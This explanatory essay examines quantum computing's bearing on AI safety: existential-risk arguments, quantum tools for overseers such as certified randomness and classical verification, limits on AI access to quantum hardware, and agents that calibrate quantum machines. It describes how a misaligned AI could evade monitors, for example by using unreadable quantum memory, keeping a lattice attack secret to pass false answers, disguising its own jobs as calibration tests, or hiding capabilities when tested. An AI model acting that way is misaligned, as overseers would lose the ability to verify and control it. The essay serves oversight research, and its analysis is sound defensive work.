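Headlines about such hybrids can overstate the quantum computer's role. *Cleveland Clinic, RIKEN and IBM Team Advance to Finals*, a press release in The Quantum Insider, describes the largest biologically meaningful molecules ever modelled with quantum computers, at up to 12,635 atoms. According to PostQuantum, the quantum processors used at most 94 qubits to collect samples, and two classical supercomputers did the heavy computing.

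### Schiffer's argument

In 2022, before most of these results, Schiffer treated quantum simulation as the only use of quantum computers that could endanger humanity's survival. The argument has four premises.

1. Humanity already runs more risk of destroying itself with technology than it can sustain, and may not learn to control technology in time.
2. Quantum simulation would speed up technology in general, by replacing slow and expensive experiments.
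3. A misaligned AI with cloud access to a quantum computer could do research that now requires people in laboratories, and could use what it learned to become more capable.
4. The worst outcomes can't be undone, so the risks deserve much more weight than the benefits.

Schiffer also worried that simulation might make some dangerous biological research easier, though skilled laboratory work would remain a major obstacle.

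Schiffer also sets out the counter-argument that the same simulations could lead to medicines, vaccines, cleaner materials and catalysts that remove carbon dioxide from the air. *Can Quantum Computation be used to mitigate existential risk?*, a student project, makes this optimistic case at greater length. Schiffer accepts these benefits but gives them less weight than the risks, and calls for research on reducing the risks while still allowing responsible use where it can be made safe.

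### How much laboratory work simulation replaces

Both the fear and the hope depend on simulation replacing a large share of research. Reiher and colleagues' plan for studying a reaction uses the quantum computer only to calculate the energy of each intermediate structure. Chemists first propose the structures and work out their shapes on classical computers. After the energy calculations, classical programs correct for temperature and predict the reaction rates. A complicated reaction can have thousands of steps. Calculating a thousand energies at 8.6 hours each would take one quantum computer about a year.

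Even a complete account of nitrogenase, the enzyme that contains FeMoco, wouldn't provide a better way to make fertiliser. Chan points out that bacteria arguably use more energy than the industrial process, although people often say that the enzyme uses far less. Someone would have to engineer an improved version of the enzyme, and nobody knows whether that is possible. The chemist Daniel Suess told Quanta Magazine that researchers are "not even close" to a full description of the reaction.

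Simulation would speed up only part of drug development. If a drug takes ten years to develop and perfect simulation eliminates one year of screening, development still takes nine years, however fast the quantum computer is. The student project suggests that quantum computing could cut drug discovery from over 15 years to months or weeks, but that would require eliminating most tests on animals and people, and simulating a molecule's electrons can't replace those tests. Simulation could save a larger share of the work on catalysts and battery materials, where chemists screen many candidates, though they would still have to make the best ones and test whether they last.

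This weakens the claim that simulation would speed up technology in general, and it weakens the claim about misaligned AI even more. A simulation would give the AI only a description of a substance. To get the substance itself, the AI would have to pay, persuade or deceive people who could make it, which Schiffer acknowledged it could already try to do. Automated laboratories that take orders over the internet would remove that obstacle, but they would be just as useful to an AI that ran its simulations on classical chips. Controlling access to laboratories therefore matters more here than controlling access to quantum computers.

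Secrecy would also be difficult. At $232,000 per energy calculation, a thousand calculations would cost $232 million and occupy a scarce machine for years, so its owner might notice. Prices will probably fall, though, and an AI that controlled its own quantum computer wouldn't have to pay them.

Schiffer is right that extinction allows no second attempt, but this applies to both the benefits and the risks of simulation. A vaccine that stopped a pandemic from ending civilisation would prevent an outcome as permanent as one a misaligned AI might cause. Irreversibility is a reason to give such outcomes great weight, but whether simulation makes them more or less likely depends largely on who can act on the results. For now, humans control nearly all the laboratories, factories and hospitals, so they would gain more than an AI would. That advantage shrinks as they hand physical work over to machines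 that AI systems run.

### Better chips for AI

Simulating molecules could make AI systems better at planning or writing software, but only indirectly, such as by leading to better materials for the chips they run on. Chipmakers need thinner insulating layers, metals that still conduct well in very narrow wires, and coatings that respond more precisely to the light that prints the circuits. A quantum computer might help them choose which compounds to try.

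Choosing a compound is a small part of the work. Researchers studied hafnium-based insulators during the 1990s, but Intel only began selling processors that used them in 2007. Before then, engineers had to find metals compatible with the insulator, deposit it in layers a few atoms thick, and do so reliably across billions of transistors. Many chip materials are also simple enough to simulate with classical methods. Quantum simulation should help most with materials whose electrons interact strongly, including some superconductors, which carry current without resistance. Even for these materials, Chan notes that the difficulty of classically simulating the ground states of a standard simplified model has so far not grown exponentially with the model's size.

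If new materials doubled the computing that a chip could do with the same electricity, every AI program would benefit, but the gain would equal only 18 months of progress at the old pace of Moore's law. The chips would also help overseers who run AI monitors, so the balance would shift mainly towards whichever companies and states got them first. A misaligned AI would have to wait for people to build the factories and install the chips, but people probably would, because the main reason to buy the chips is to run more powerful AI.

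## Using quantum hardware to check AI systems, and checking AI systems that use it

If a quantum computer let overseers check an AI system's work faster or more thoroughly, it would give humans a direct advantage. So far, researchers have found few safety checks that it would speed up, and the most important checks are limited more by a shortage of human judgment than by a shortage of computing power. An AI system that ran part of its work on a quantum computer would also be harder to inspect. A classical computer can in principle confirm that a quantum computation gave the right answer, but the method is too demanding for today's machines.

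### Computing power without insight

Sevilla and Moreno summarised quantum computing for safety researchers in three heuristics.

1. **Quantum speedup.** A quantum computer is at most exponentially faster than a classical one, and usually only quadratically faster.
2. **Quantum obfuscation.** Nobody can efficiently read the state of a quantum computer while it is running.
3. **Quantum isolation.** A quantum computer can't interact with the outside world without losing at least part of its superposition.

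Sevilla and Moreno concluded from the first heuristic that safety researchers could treat a quantum computer as a faster ordinary one. In their account, researchers usually state a problem precisely, then find a solution in theory, then write an inefficient program, and finally write a practical one. Computer chess went through these stages between Claude Shannon's 1950 paper and Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997. Extra computing power helps mainly in the last stages. They thought that alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, was still in the first stage because nobody had a definition that captured the whole problem, so a quantum computer's extra computing power would not provide the insight researchers lacked.

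Sevilla and Moreno also divided safety work into incentive design, building an agent that pursues good goals, and active oversight, watching an agent that may not and stepping in when necessary. They argued that hardware makes no difference to incentive design, because a design that is safe only while the agent lacks a much faster computer isn't really safe. That standard is sensible, but few real safeguards meet it. A signature check on software, for example, restrains an AI system only while the system can't forge the signature. They found their possible exceptions in active oversight. Two of these assume that the overseer has a quantum computer and the AI system doesn't, and whether such unequal access could last is a separate question.

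### Which safety checks are short of computing power?

In the first proposal, the overseer uses quantum speedups to check in a reasonable time what the AI system would need exponential time to check for itself. Sevilla and Moreno suggested that this could help when one AI system designs and verifies a stronger successor. The verifier would have a quantum computer, and the successor would get one only after passing. They didn't name a specific check. A suitable one has to be limited by computing power and have a known quantum speedup, and three candidates come close.

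One is proving that a neural network is robust, meaning that no small change to an input, such as a slightly altered photograph, will change its answer. Many networks consist of units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If a small change to the input could switch a unit on or off, the proof has to cover both possibilities, so each undecided unit doubles the number of cases. *Quantum Robustness Verification* (2022) proposes splitting this work between a quantum and a classical computer, and describes itself as the first attempt to certify neural networks with quantum computers. With 79 undecided units there are about 6 × 10²³ cases, which Grover's algorithm and the classical cluster in the earlier example would each take 20 years to search. Large networks can have far more undecided units than that. Classical programs cope by ruling out whole groups of cases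 at once, so here too a quantum method should be compared with those programs rather than with a search of every case.

Quantum computers might also be used to measure rare failures. Suppose a language model does something dangerous on one prompt in a billion. Random testing needs about a billion runs to find an example, while a relative of Grover's algorithm needs about 25,000 rounds, each of which runs the model forwards and then backwards. If one run of a modest model takes a billion operations at a microsecond each, the quantum test would take about a year and a half. An AI chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would finish the billion classical runs in 17 minutes.

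The third candidate, quantum simulation, has a stronger speedup. If an AI system claimed that a new compound was stable, an overseer could test the claim by simulating the compound on a quantum computer. This would be useful if the AI had no such machine and classical methods failed for that compound. The overseer would still need a laboratory to find out whether the compound was safe.

Most oversight depends on judgments that no program can yet replace. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the example of an AI system that writes a long legal contract. A lawyer could read every clause, but doing so for each training example would be too expensive. Computer scientists represent the lawyer as an oracle, a source of answers whose workings nobody can see. Grover's algorithm reduces the number of questions only if the oracle can answer a superposition of them. A lawyer has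 to read one clause at a time, so a quantum computer can't save the lawyer's time, which is the scarce resource in this case.

Classical methods can save some of this checking. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) tested one on a program that asks an image classifier to judge up to 67 million partial views of a handwritten digit and then reports the majority verdict. A verifier confirmed the verdict after checking only about 80 of the judgments. This worked because the majority was large. Reversing it would have required falsifying around 30% of the judgments, which 80 random checks would miss less than once in a trillion attempts. The method also makes the AI system prove that it combined the judgments correctly. The method doesn't assume that any AI is honest, unlike debate, an older proposal in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge.

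### Rewards and audits that an AI cannot predict

The second proposal concerns reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. One defence, adversarial blinding, keeps the system from learning how its score is produced. Sevilla and Moreno suggested basing the reward on a probability distribution that only a quantum computer can sample from, so that an AI system on classical chips couldn't work out the reward in advance.

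It is hard to see what such a reward would look like. A reward has to reflect how well the system did its job, but the best-tested distributions of this kind come from random quantum circuits, whose output looks like noise. An overseer who only wants to add unpredictable noise can generate it with an ordinary cipher and a secret 128-bit key. Many reward hacks also don't involve prediction. For example, a system that writes programs may find that a wrong program passes the tests.

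Unpredictable numbers are useful for choosing what to audit. If an overseer has time to read only 1% of an AI system's work, choosing that 1% at random keeps the system from behaving well only in the work that will be read. A cheap random number generator is good enough if the overseer trusts it. That trust may be missing if the AI system maintains the generator, or if two rival companies have to agree on which data centre an inspector visits. Nobody can tell from a string of bits alone whether someone chose it in advance.

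Quantum computers can solve this problem, which classical computation alone can't. Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025), in *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, sent random circuits over the internet to a 56-qubit Quantinuum machine and asked for one measured string of bits from each. Such a circuit produces some strings more often than others. To check that the machine had run the circuits, the researchers calculated the ideal probability of each string in a sample, averaged these probabilities, multiplied by 2⁵⁶ and subtracted 1. A perfect machine would score about 1, and random guessing about 0. Quantinuum's machine scored 0.32, just above the required 0.3. It took 2.15 seconds per string on average, while the Frontier supercomputer would have needed 100 seconds to simulate one circuit. Even a dishonest operator would therefore have had to get many of the strings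 from real quantum measurements, whose results nobody can know in advance.

The experiment certified 71,313 random bits out of about 1.7 million returned. Several supercomputers checked 1,522 of the 30,010 strings, a task that would have taken Frontier alone about 42 hours. The guarantee holds only against opponents who mix genuine quantum results with the best known classical simulations.

*Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states* (Liu, Niroula and colleagues, 2025) describes a second experiment, which gave cheats much less time. The researchers sent a circuit to Quantinuum's Helios one layer at a time and held back the instruction on how to measure the 64 qubits until the state was ready. Helios returned the result about 30 milliseconds later, although the whole process took 0.9 seconds. The score rose to 0.586. The first experiment needed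 to start with perfectly random bits, but this one could start with biased or partly predictable bits and turn them into nearly perfectly random ones. The short delay also limits how far away an opponent can be, because a signal can't travel more than 4,500 kilometres and back in 30 milliseconds.

An AI system that found a much faster way to simulate these circuits could cheat in future rounds, though bits already produced by the second method would stay secure. Certified randomness is the clearest example of a demonstrated quantum tool for overseers that has no classical substitute. But it helps only when people distrust the source of their random numbers. Overseers can use it to choose which 1% of the work to read, and someone still has to understand that work.

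### Reading a quantum computation while it runs

An AI system could be harder to monitor if it did part of its work on a quantum computer. An overseer can pause a classical program, copy its memory, examine the copy and let the program continue. But measuring a quantum computer partway through a computation replaces its superposition with a single outcome, and the no-cloning theorem prevents the overseer from copying the state first. The overseer would have to prepare the same state repeatedly, measure it in different ways, and reconstruct it from the statistics, a process called tomography. A general state of 50 qubits has 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, amplitudes to estimate. Even one run per amplitude would take 36 years at a microsecond per run, and accurate estimates would need many more runs.

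Narrower questions are much easier to answer. An overseer can use the swap test to estimate how closely a state matches a known one. This takes about 10,000 runs for an accuracy of 0.01, however many amplitudes the state has. Sevilla and Moreno also proposed a quantum tripwire, an extra qubit that changes from 0 to 1 in any part of the superposition where the computation meets a forbidden condition. If the condition never occurs, measuring this qubit gives 0 and doesn't disturb the computation. Quantum error correction relies on similar measurements.

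If the forbidden condition has a one-in-a-million probability, a single measurement of the tripwire will almost certainly miss it. A result of 0 still removes the forbidden part from the superposition, and the computation continues without it. To detect the condition, the overseer could use a quantum method that needs about a thousand repetitions instead of a million. Defining the condition is harder. A tripwire can detect that a number has exceeded a limit, but nobody knows how to write a circuit that recognises a harmful intention.

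Sevilla and Moreno considered whether quantum isolation might reveal when an AI system had interacted with the outside world, since any interaction collapses part of the quantum state. They concluded that it wouldn't, because the overseer's own measurement also collapses the state, and the overseer can't tell which collapse came first. Isolation also doesn't confine the AI, because a quantum computer can always send out classical results.

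An overseer can still inspect the quantum program, which is an ordinary list of gates, and any record kept by the classical controller that applies them. Sevilla and Moreno left open whether future systems would be quantum agents or classical agents that use quantum computers for particular calculations. The evidence on machine learning favours classical agents. In that case, the AI's weights and most of its working remain on classical chips, and only the calculations it sends to the quantum computer are hard to observe.

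Even this limited use would affect one promising method of oversight. In Guan and colleagues' method, the overseer saves the AI's state, asks a question, then restores that state before asking another, so that no answer can depend on earlier questions. The method's guarantee fails if the AI has any memory the overseer can't restore, and a quantum computer's qubits would be such a memory.

Cryptographers have met the same difficulty. In *Post-Quantum Succinct Arguments*, Chiesa, Ma and colleagues (2021) explain that many security proofs assume an attacker can be run repeatedly from one saved state, which fails if the attacker is a quantum computer. If a classical attacker gives an acceptable answer half the time, recording ten acceptable answers takes about 20 attempts. For a quantum attacker with the same success rate, the older technique guaranteed only about a one in 500,000 chance of recording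 ten, because each measurement can damage the state. Chiesa and colleagues showed how to repair the state well enough after each answer to record as many as the proof needs. Their method works for protocols in which measuring an acceptable answer makes no detectable difference, but not for arbitrary computations.

### How a classical computer can check a quantum one

Some quantum results are easy to check. If a quantum computer factors a number, for example, anyone can multiply the factors to see whether they give the original number. But a yes-or-no answer about how a complicated quantum system will behave usually has no such simple check. In 2004, the physicist Daniel Gottesman asked whether a classical computer could check such answers. Researchers first found methods that gave the verifier a small quantum computer, or that used two entangled quantum computers that couldn't communicate.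 *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations* (Mahadev, 2018) showed that a purely classical verifier can check a single untrusted quantum computer.

The verifier first uses the list of gates to work out a formula for the energy of an imaginary physical system, which has a low-energy state only if the answer is right. An honest quantum computer can prepare such a state by putting the successive stages of its calculation into superposition. Estimating the energy requires only two kinds of measurement on each qubit, the standard one and one that applies a Hadamard gate first. The verifier has no qubits, so the quantum computer has to make the measurements, and the rest of the protocol prevents it from misreporting the results.

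The protocol depends on functions that give the same output for exactly two inputs, a pair called a claw. For example, 2² and 7² both leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 15. The difference between 2 and 7 is 5, a factor of 15, so finding the claw also factors the number. With a very large number, finding a claw is as hard as factoring, but someone who already knows the factors, a secret called a trapdoor, can find both inputs easily. Because a quantum computer can factor, Mahadev instead used a function based on learning with errors, the kind of problem that the post-quantum standard ML-KEM relies on.

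1. **Keys.** The verifier secretly decides how it wants each qubit measured and sends a function to match. For a Hadamard measurement, the function has claws. For a standard measurement, every input has a different output. The quantum computer can't tell which kind it has received.
2. **Commitment.** The quantum computer applies each function in superposition, measures the output and sends it to the verifier. If the function has claws, a qubit in the state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ becomes α|0⟩|x₀⟩ + β|1⟩|x₁⟩, where x₀ and x₁ are the two inputs that give this output. The verifier can calculate both inputs with the trapdoor. The quantum computer holds them in superposition but can't find out both.
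3. **Challenge.** The verifier chooses one of two rounds at random. In a test round, the quantum computer makes standard measurements and has to return an input that really gives the output it sent. In a Hadamard round, it applies Hadamard gates, measures everything, and returns a bit and a string for each qubit.
4. **Decoding.** In a Hadamard round, the verifier uses the claw to correct the returned bit. If the inputs are 010 and 111, which are 2 and 7 in binary, they differ in the first and third places. The verifier flips the bit if the returned string has a 1 in exactly one of those places. For a qubit that needed a standard measurement, the verifier ignores the reply and uses the trapdoor to read the result from the output sent earlier.

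To pass the test rounds reliably, the quantum computer has to hold a state of the right form. Since it can't find the claws, it also can't steer the corrected bits towards a chosen energy. The verifier estimates the energy from the results of many rounds and accepts the answer if the estimate is low enough.

According to *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations with Efficient Verifier* (2019), a cheating machine has up to a 3/4 chance of passing one run. Its chance of passing 100 independent runs is at most about 3 in 10 trillion. The paper also develops a version that requires less work from the verifier. *Non-interactive classical verification of quantum computation* (2019) makes the chance of error negligible and removes the exchange of messages after an initial setup. *Quantum Rewinding for IOP-Based Succinct Arguments* (2024) notes that other researchers have since shortened the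 proofs. *Separating Non-Interactive Classical Verification of Quantum Computation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) calls Mahadev's protocol a landmark and adds that it covers problems in which a quantum state serves as the proof.

### An assumption about the AI's mathematics

The protocol is secure only if the quantum computer can't solve learning with errors. Mahadev used the unstructured form of the problem. According to CIRG, the AI models behind the lattice attack of November 2026 found no better method for solving that form.

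The assumption is riskier in AI oversight than in ordinary cloud computing. An AI system capable of deceiving its overseers about a quantum computation might also be good at finding new attacks on lattice cryptography. If it found one and kept it secret, it could make false answers pass verification. Guan and colleagues give similar reasons for avoiding cryptographic assumptions in their own protocol. The two older approaches to verification don't rely on cryptography. One of them gives overseers a good reason to own quantum hardware, because a small trusted quantum device can help check a much larger untrusted one.

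### Experiments on eight and eleven qubits

In *Towards experimental classical verification of quantum computation*, Stricker, Carrasco and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version of Mahadev's protocol on eight trapped ions in Innsbruck. The computation they checked used a single qubit and one gate with an adjustable angle. The energy claim needed two qubits, and the protocol's functions needed six more. An estimated energy below 0.4 confirmed the answer "yes". A perfect machine would have passed for angles up to about 39 degrees, but errors limited the real one to about 11 degrees.

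The extra steps caused many of those errors. The fidelity of one of their states was about 95% when the team measured the two main qubits directly, and about 85% when they went through the other six. The team's functions also had only four possible inputs, so the quantum computer could easily have found the claws, and the experiment offered no real security. Stricker and colleagues say the full protocol is too demanding for current hardware.

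*Interactive Proofs of Quantumness via Mid-Circuit Measurements* (Zhu, Kahanamoku-Meyer and colleagues, 2021) reports a related experiment on an easier claim. The verifier checks only that a machine is doing something quantum, not that the result of any particular computation is correct. The team used up to 11 trapped ions and 145 gates. It had to measure some ions partway through, so it moved them about half a millimetre away to keep scattered light from disturbing the rest. In a protocol based on learning with errors, the machine beat the classical limit every time. In another, based on squares and remainders, it beat the limit for every number except 21, which needed the longest circuit.

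These limits apply to problems too large for a classical computer to solve, and the experiment's problems were smaller than that. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a convincing demonstration would need about 1,600 qubits, roughly 16 times as many as Helios has. Checking a useful computation would take more qubits, because the machine would have to run both the computation and the cryptography. For some time, then, an AI system could run quantum computations that its overseers had no efficient way to verify. The machines that can run such computations today are small, and the companies that operate them can see every program they run.

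### A right answer and a safe goal

Mahadev's protocol confirms that a particular quantum circuit produces a particular answer. If an AI system reports that a catalyst will lower the energy barrier of a reaction, the protocol could in principle show that the report is true. It can't show why the AI system ran the calculation or what it will do with the catalyst, and a system with harmful goals also has reason to calculate correctly.

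Extending the protocol from answers to goals would require a precise definition of a safe goal, the kind of definition Sevilla and Moreno say is missing. The verifier has to turn the whole computation into a list of gates, and nobody can write human judgment that way. Classical proof systems can avoid this problem by treating human judgment as an oracle, but Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient method can verify every computation that consults an oracle. If the result could depend on any single answer from the oracle, the verifier has to check them all.

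Safety questions often have this form. For example, one hidden back door can make a program of a million lines unsafe. If the AI system has altered a single line, 80 random checks have about a one in 12,500 chance of finding it. Eighty spot checks were enough for the handwritten digits because a few mistakes rarely change a majority vote among thousands of judgments. Chen and colleagues suggest making judgments more reliable by rephrasing questions or asking several people, which guards against the judges' mistakes but doesn't help anyone find the altered line.

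### How alignment research has changed since 2019

Sevilla and Moreno reviewed three research agendas of their time and found that most of the work was on incentive design. This was one of their main reasons for thinking that the difficulty of reading quantum states wouldn't matter much. The field has since moved towards active oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists priorities that include testing models for dangerous abilities, monitoring AI agents as they work, and intervening when something goes wrong. If advanced AI systems came to depend on quantum computers, the difficulty of reading quantum states would now affect a central part of safety research.

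Alignment research also no longer has to begin with a precise definition. Researchers still haven't agreed on a definition of alignment, but they now learn a lot by experimenting on capable models. More computing power helps because it lets them train more test models and run more evaluations. But this work is mostly training and running neural networks, for which quantum computers have no known practical advantage.

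Some current problems barely figured in the 2019 discussion. Bengio and colleagues report that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and may then hide their capabilities, and that developers use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, which may make the oversight hard for people to verify. A quantum computer could run more tests only if it ran the model faster, and a model that recognises tests could pass the additional ones too. Sevilla and Moreno's conclusion that quantum computing has little to offer alignment research therefore still holds, but for different reasons. Overseers mainly lack tests that a model can't recognise and ways to understand what it is doing, and no known quantum algorithm provides either.

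## Could access to quantum computers be kept on the human side?

Some of the ways an overseer might use a quantum computer work only if the AI system doesn't have one too. While quantum computers are few and large, people can probably keep an AI system that has escaped its owners' control from using them. It will be much harder to restrict access for AI systems that the quantum computers' owners use to run the machines, which laboratories have already started doing.

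### A penny that always comes up heads

Meyer (1999), in *Quantum strategies*, used a simple game to show how much of an advantage unequal access can give. Captain Picard, from *Star Trek*, puts a penny heads up in a box. His opponent, Q, chooses whether to flip it, then Picard does, then Q does again. Neither can see the penny until the end, and Q wins if it is heads up.

With ordinary moves, the penny ends heads up when the total number of flips is even. If Picard flips it with probability one half, the total is even half the time, whatever Q does. Q can limit Picard to the same odds by also flipping at random, so neither can expect to win more than half the games.

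Now suppose the penny behaves like a qubit and Q can apply a Hadamard gate. Q's first move turns heads, |H⟩, into the superposition (|H⟩ + |T⟩)/√2. If Picard flips the penny, heads and tails swap and the state becomes (|T⟩ + |H⟩)/√2, which is the same as before. Q's second Hadamard gate turns it back into |H⟩, so Q wins every time. Q has many other winning strategies, according to *Non-Abelian strategies in quantum penny flip game* (2017).

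Q is no longer certain to win when Picard also has quantum moves. Picard can reverse the sign of the tails amplitude, which gives (|H⟩ − |T⟩)/√2, and Q's second Hadamard gate then produces tails. If Q learns of this, Q can change the last move to undo it, and Picard can then change his own move. Meyer proved that this game has no pair of fixed quantum strategies that neither player would want to change, but that such a pair always exists if the players can randomise. Picard's best plan is to choose at random among leaving the penny, flipping it, reversing the sign, and doing both. The penny is then equally likely to come up heads or tails whatever Q does next, so each player again wins half the time.

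Q's advantage also depends on the rules. If the game ended after Picard's turn, a random flip would still limit Q to winning half the time. If Picard could look into the box on his turn, he would see either heads or tails. Looking would destroy the superposition, and Q's second gate would then leave the result to chance. *Do quantum strategies always win?* (2014) analyses a version with entangled coins, in which a classical player who flips with the right probability can beat the quantum player.

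This limits what the game can show about real contests. Van Enk writes in *Classical Rules in Quantum Games* that "if you change the rules, you change the game", so one should check whether the underlying problem allows the new moves. Codebreaking is the closest real case, because factoring is a real problem that a quantum attacker can solve and a classical defender can't stop them from solving. But the defender, unlike Picard, can stop playing by switching to post-quantum cryptography. Meyer's game also leaves out the cost of a quantum computer, and its rules fix in advance who has one, whereas in practice people can buy, rent or steal access.

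### Who owns the machines

In 2022, Schiffer listed Google, IBM, Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba as the field's large companies, though Alibaba closed its quantum laboratory the following year. Specialist firms such as Quantinuum, IonQ, QuEra and PsiQuantum also build quantum computers, as do universities and state laboratories. Three of the large companies are also central to AI. Google develops both the Gemini models and the Willow quantum chip. Microsoft and Amazon design quantum chips, rent out time on other firms' quantum computers, and supply computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic.

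AI chip makers are also moving into quantum computing. *AMD plans to invest in PsiQuantum as they team up on quantum* (Popa, 2026) reports that the two companies will jointly design the computing systems that run large quantum computers. PsiQuantum already used AMD's reprogrammable chips, and the deal adds the GPUs that AMD sells for AI. Neither company said how much AMD will invest. NVIDIA's venture capital arm invested in PsiQuantum, Quantinuum and QuEra in 2025. An AI system working inside one of these companies might need only a few more permissions to use a quantum computer.

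Most outside users reach quantum computers over the internet, sending a program and receiving the measurement results. Some companies also sell the machines, and QuEra offers both cloud access and installation at the customer's site. There seems to be no public count of how much machine time goes to cloud customers.

### Why access looks controllable

An AI system that copied itself onto a stolen server could not take a quantum computer with it. Even the smallest codebreaking design described earlier needs more than 20,000 physical qubits. Such a machine would take years to build and would need specialised refrigerators or lasers, as well as staff to maintain it. The AI would have to use a machine at a known site, where the owner could cut off its access.

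The owner can also read the programs that customers send. Codebreaking would be easy to spot, since breaking one RSA key would occupy an entire machine for days on most estimates. A customer could try to hide the program using a method Urmila Mahadev published in 2017, which lets a classical user run a quantum computation on encrypted data so that the operator can't see what the machine is working on. But the method would take many more qubits, and an operator could refuse any job it couldn't read.

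Some governments already control exports of quantum computers. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced controls on the computers and their components to match those of several other countries. The components include low-temperature chips and signal amplifiers, according to EMSNow's *BIS Imposes New Export Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor and Additive Manufacturing Technologies*. The American Institute of Physics reports that exporters need a licence unless the destination has equivalent controls. The department did not require licences for foreign researchers working with the technology in the United States, but it can add that requirement later.

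The export controls depend on the number of qubits and the error rate of the controlled-NOT gate. A machine with 34 to 99 qubits needs a licence only if the gate fails at most once in 10,000 operations. For 100 to 199 qubits the limit is once in 1,000, and a machine with 2,000 or more needs a licence whatever its error rate. Several governments adopted these limits after secret talks, and PC Gamer's *Multiple governments around the world have secretly agreed to restrict the export* describes scientists' puzzlement over them.

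Some of the best current machines appear to fall outside the controls. Helios has 98 qubits and makes about 8 errors in 10,000 operations, while Willow has 105 qubits and makes about 3 in 1,000. IonQ says its systems are in a category that exporters can generally ship without a licence. The controls therefore do little now, but they would require a licence for the machines that matter most. One large enough to break RSA, for example, would have far more than 2,000 qubits.

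### What the rules leave open

Most of these controls apply to shipping a machine or its parts abroad. IonQ says providing cloud services is not an export-controlled activity. Open Quantum, another provider, takes the same view in *Export Compliance*, citing Commerce Department opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. It screens its users and doesn't offer its service where US sanctions or export restrictions forbid it.

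AI chips used to have the same loophole. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that Chinese companies could use the cloud to rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. In November 2026 the US government moved to close the loophole with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to foreign data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule's official summary mentions only semiconductors, so renting time on a quantum computer is probably no more restricted than before.

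Governments could restrict quantum cloud services. In 2022, US measures against Russia's quantum computing already applied to service providers as well as manufacturers and exporters, according to the law firm Steptoe. Industry is pushing for looser controls. Ivezic (2026), in *Quantum Export Controls*, reports that the European trade group QuIC wants faster licensing and easier exports to South Korea, though it offers no data on how long licences take.

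Even a strict rule on cloud access would leave much of the problem with misaligned AI unaddressed, because export rules restrict users by country. An AI agent that works for a chemist in Boston uses an American account and passes the same checks as the chemist.

### AI agents that already run quantum hardware

Before a superconducting chip can compute, someone has to find the right frequency, pulse strength and readout settings for each qubit. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Calibration*, gave this job to an AI agent after experts taught it the procedures on smaller chips. The agent calibrated 108 qubits of a 112-qubit chip in 4.7 hours without human help. Experts took four to five times as long to calibrate all 112, but they were more thorough. They tuned each qubit to the point where it was least sensitive to noise, while the agent only got near that point. The agent's qubits typically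 kept their superpositions for 7.9 microseconds, compared with 14.4 for the experts' qubits.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) put an agent in charge of routine maintenance on a neutral-atom quantum processor for 90 days, during which it checked the instruments, aligned lasers and tuned gates (*Agent-Based Autonomous Calibration and Control of a Neutral-Atom Quantum Processor*). An agent from the French company Pasqal turns instructions in plain English into quantum programs and runs them on a real machine, according to a Chinese newspaper report (Zhang, 2026, *AI智能体能自主生成并运行量子计算代码*). An earlier system, k-agents, ran experiments on a superconducting processor for hours and produced entangled states, according to *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025).

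| System | Hardware | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-agents | Superconducting processor | Planned and ran experiments for hours | Supplied the laboratory knowledge |
| Xu and colleagues, June 2026 | 112 superconducting qubits | Calibrated 108 of them | Taught it beforehand on smaller chips |
| Pasqal, August 2026 | Pasqal's quantum computer | Wrote and ran simulations based on three papers | Guided it, heavily in one case |
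| Guo and colleagues, November 2026 | Array with room for over 1,000 atoms | Logged 877 maintenance tasks | Set goals and approved unusual steps |

Arai (2026), in *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins*, went further and let agents choose the research question. The agents worked with quantum spins in diamond, a simpler system than a quantum computer. Their first experiment agreed with their theory, but repeated reference measurements showed that the signal had drifted. The agents treated the result as inconclusive and redesigned the measurement, and the new experiment supported the theory.

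Guo and colleagues did not compare their agent's decisions with those of human operators, and these systems still depend on people. But an AI system can gain access to a laboratory's equipment without running the laboratory alone. In Guo and colleagues' laboratory, ordinary software outside the language model limits what the agent can do, such as how far it can move a mirror in one step. These limits protect the equipment, but people can't use them to find out what a computation is for.

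AI companies can't prevent this use by refusing service. Xu and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Code as the agent software, but the model inside it was a modified version of Alibaba's Qwen, which anyone can download. It has 35 billion weights, few enough to run on a single server.

### Employees' AI and outsiders' AI

An escaped AI system would need an account on a quantum computer. It might steal one or persuade someone to open one. An AI system that works for the computer's owner or a customer already has access. A provider can check who holds the account, but it usually can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote the program. Sevilla and Moreno weren't sure that people could reliably keep an AI system away from quantum computers even while verifying it.

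A calibration agent is a particular concern because it controls the machine more directly than any customer does. It might be able to run its own programs between customers' jobs and describe them as tests. Keeping a record with separate software and requiring a person to approve any long computation would make that harder. These checks would also need to catch short computations, since recovering a signing key might take only minutes.

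Owners could instead keep general-purpose AI away from the controls and rely on narrower software, such as the learning algorithm Google used for calibration, though this may be slower. Calibrating 100,000 qubits one chip at a time would take about six months at the pace of Xu and colleagues' agent and at least two years at the human pace. Laboratories can calibrate several chips at once, but they have to repeat the work as the settings drift. Large machines will need some automation, and a general-purpose agent is attractive because it can also deal with unexpected faults.

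Schiffer points to the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, people know too little about a technology to justify restricting it, and by the time they know enough, it has spread too far to control. Separate records and human approval avoid much of this dilemma because they don't ban anything. They would also be a small burden now, while there are few machines and none can yet break a widely used code.

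### Which humans would gain

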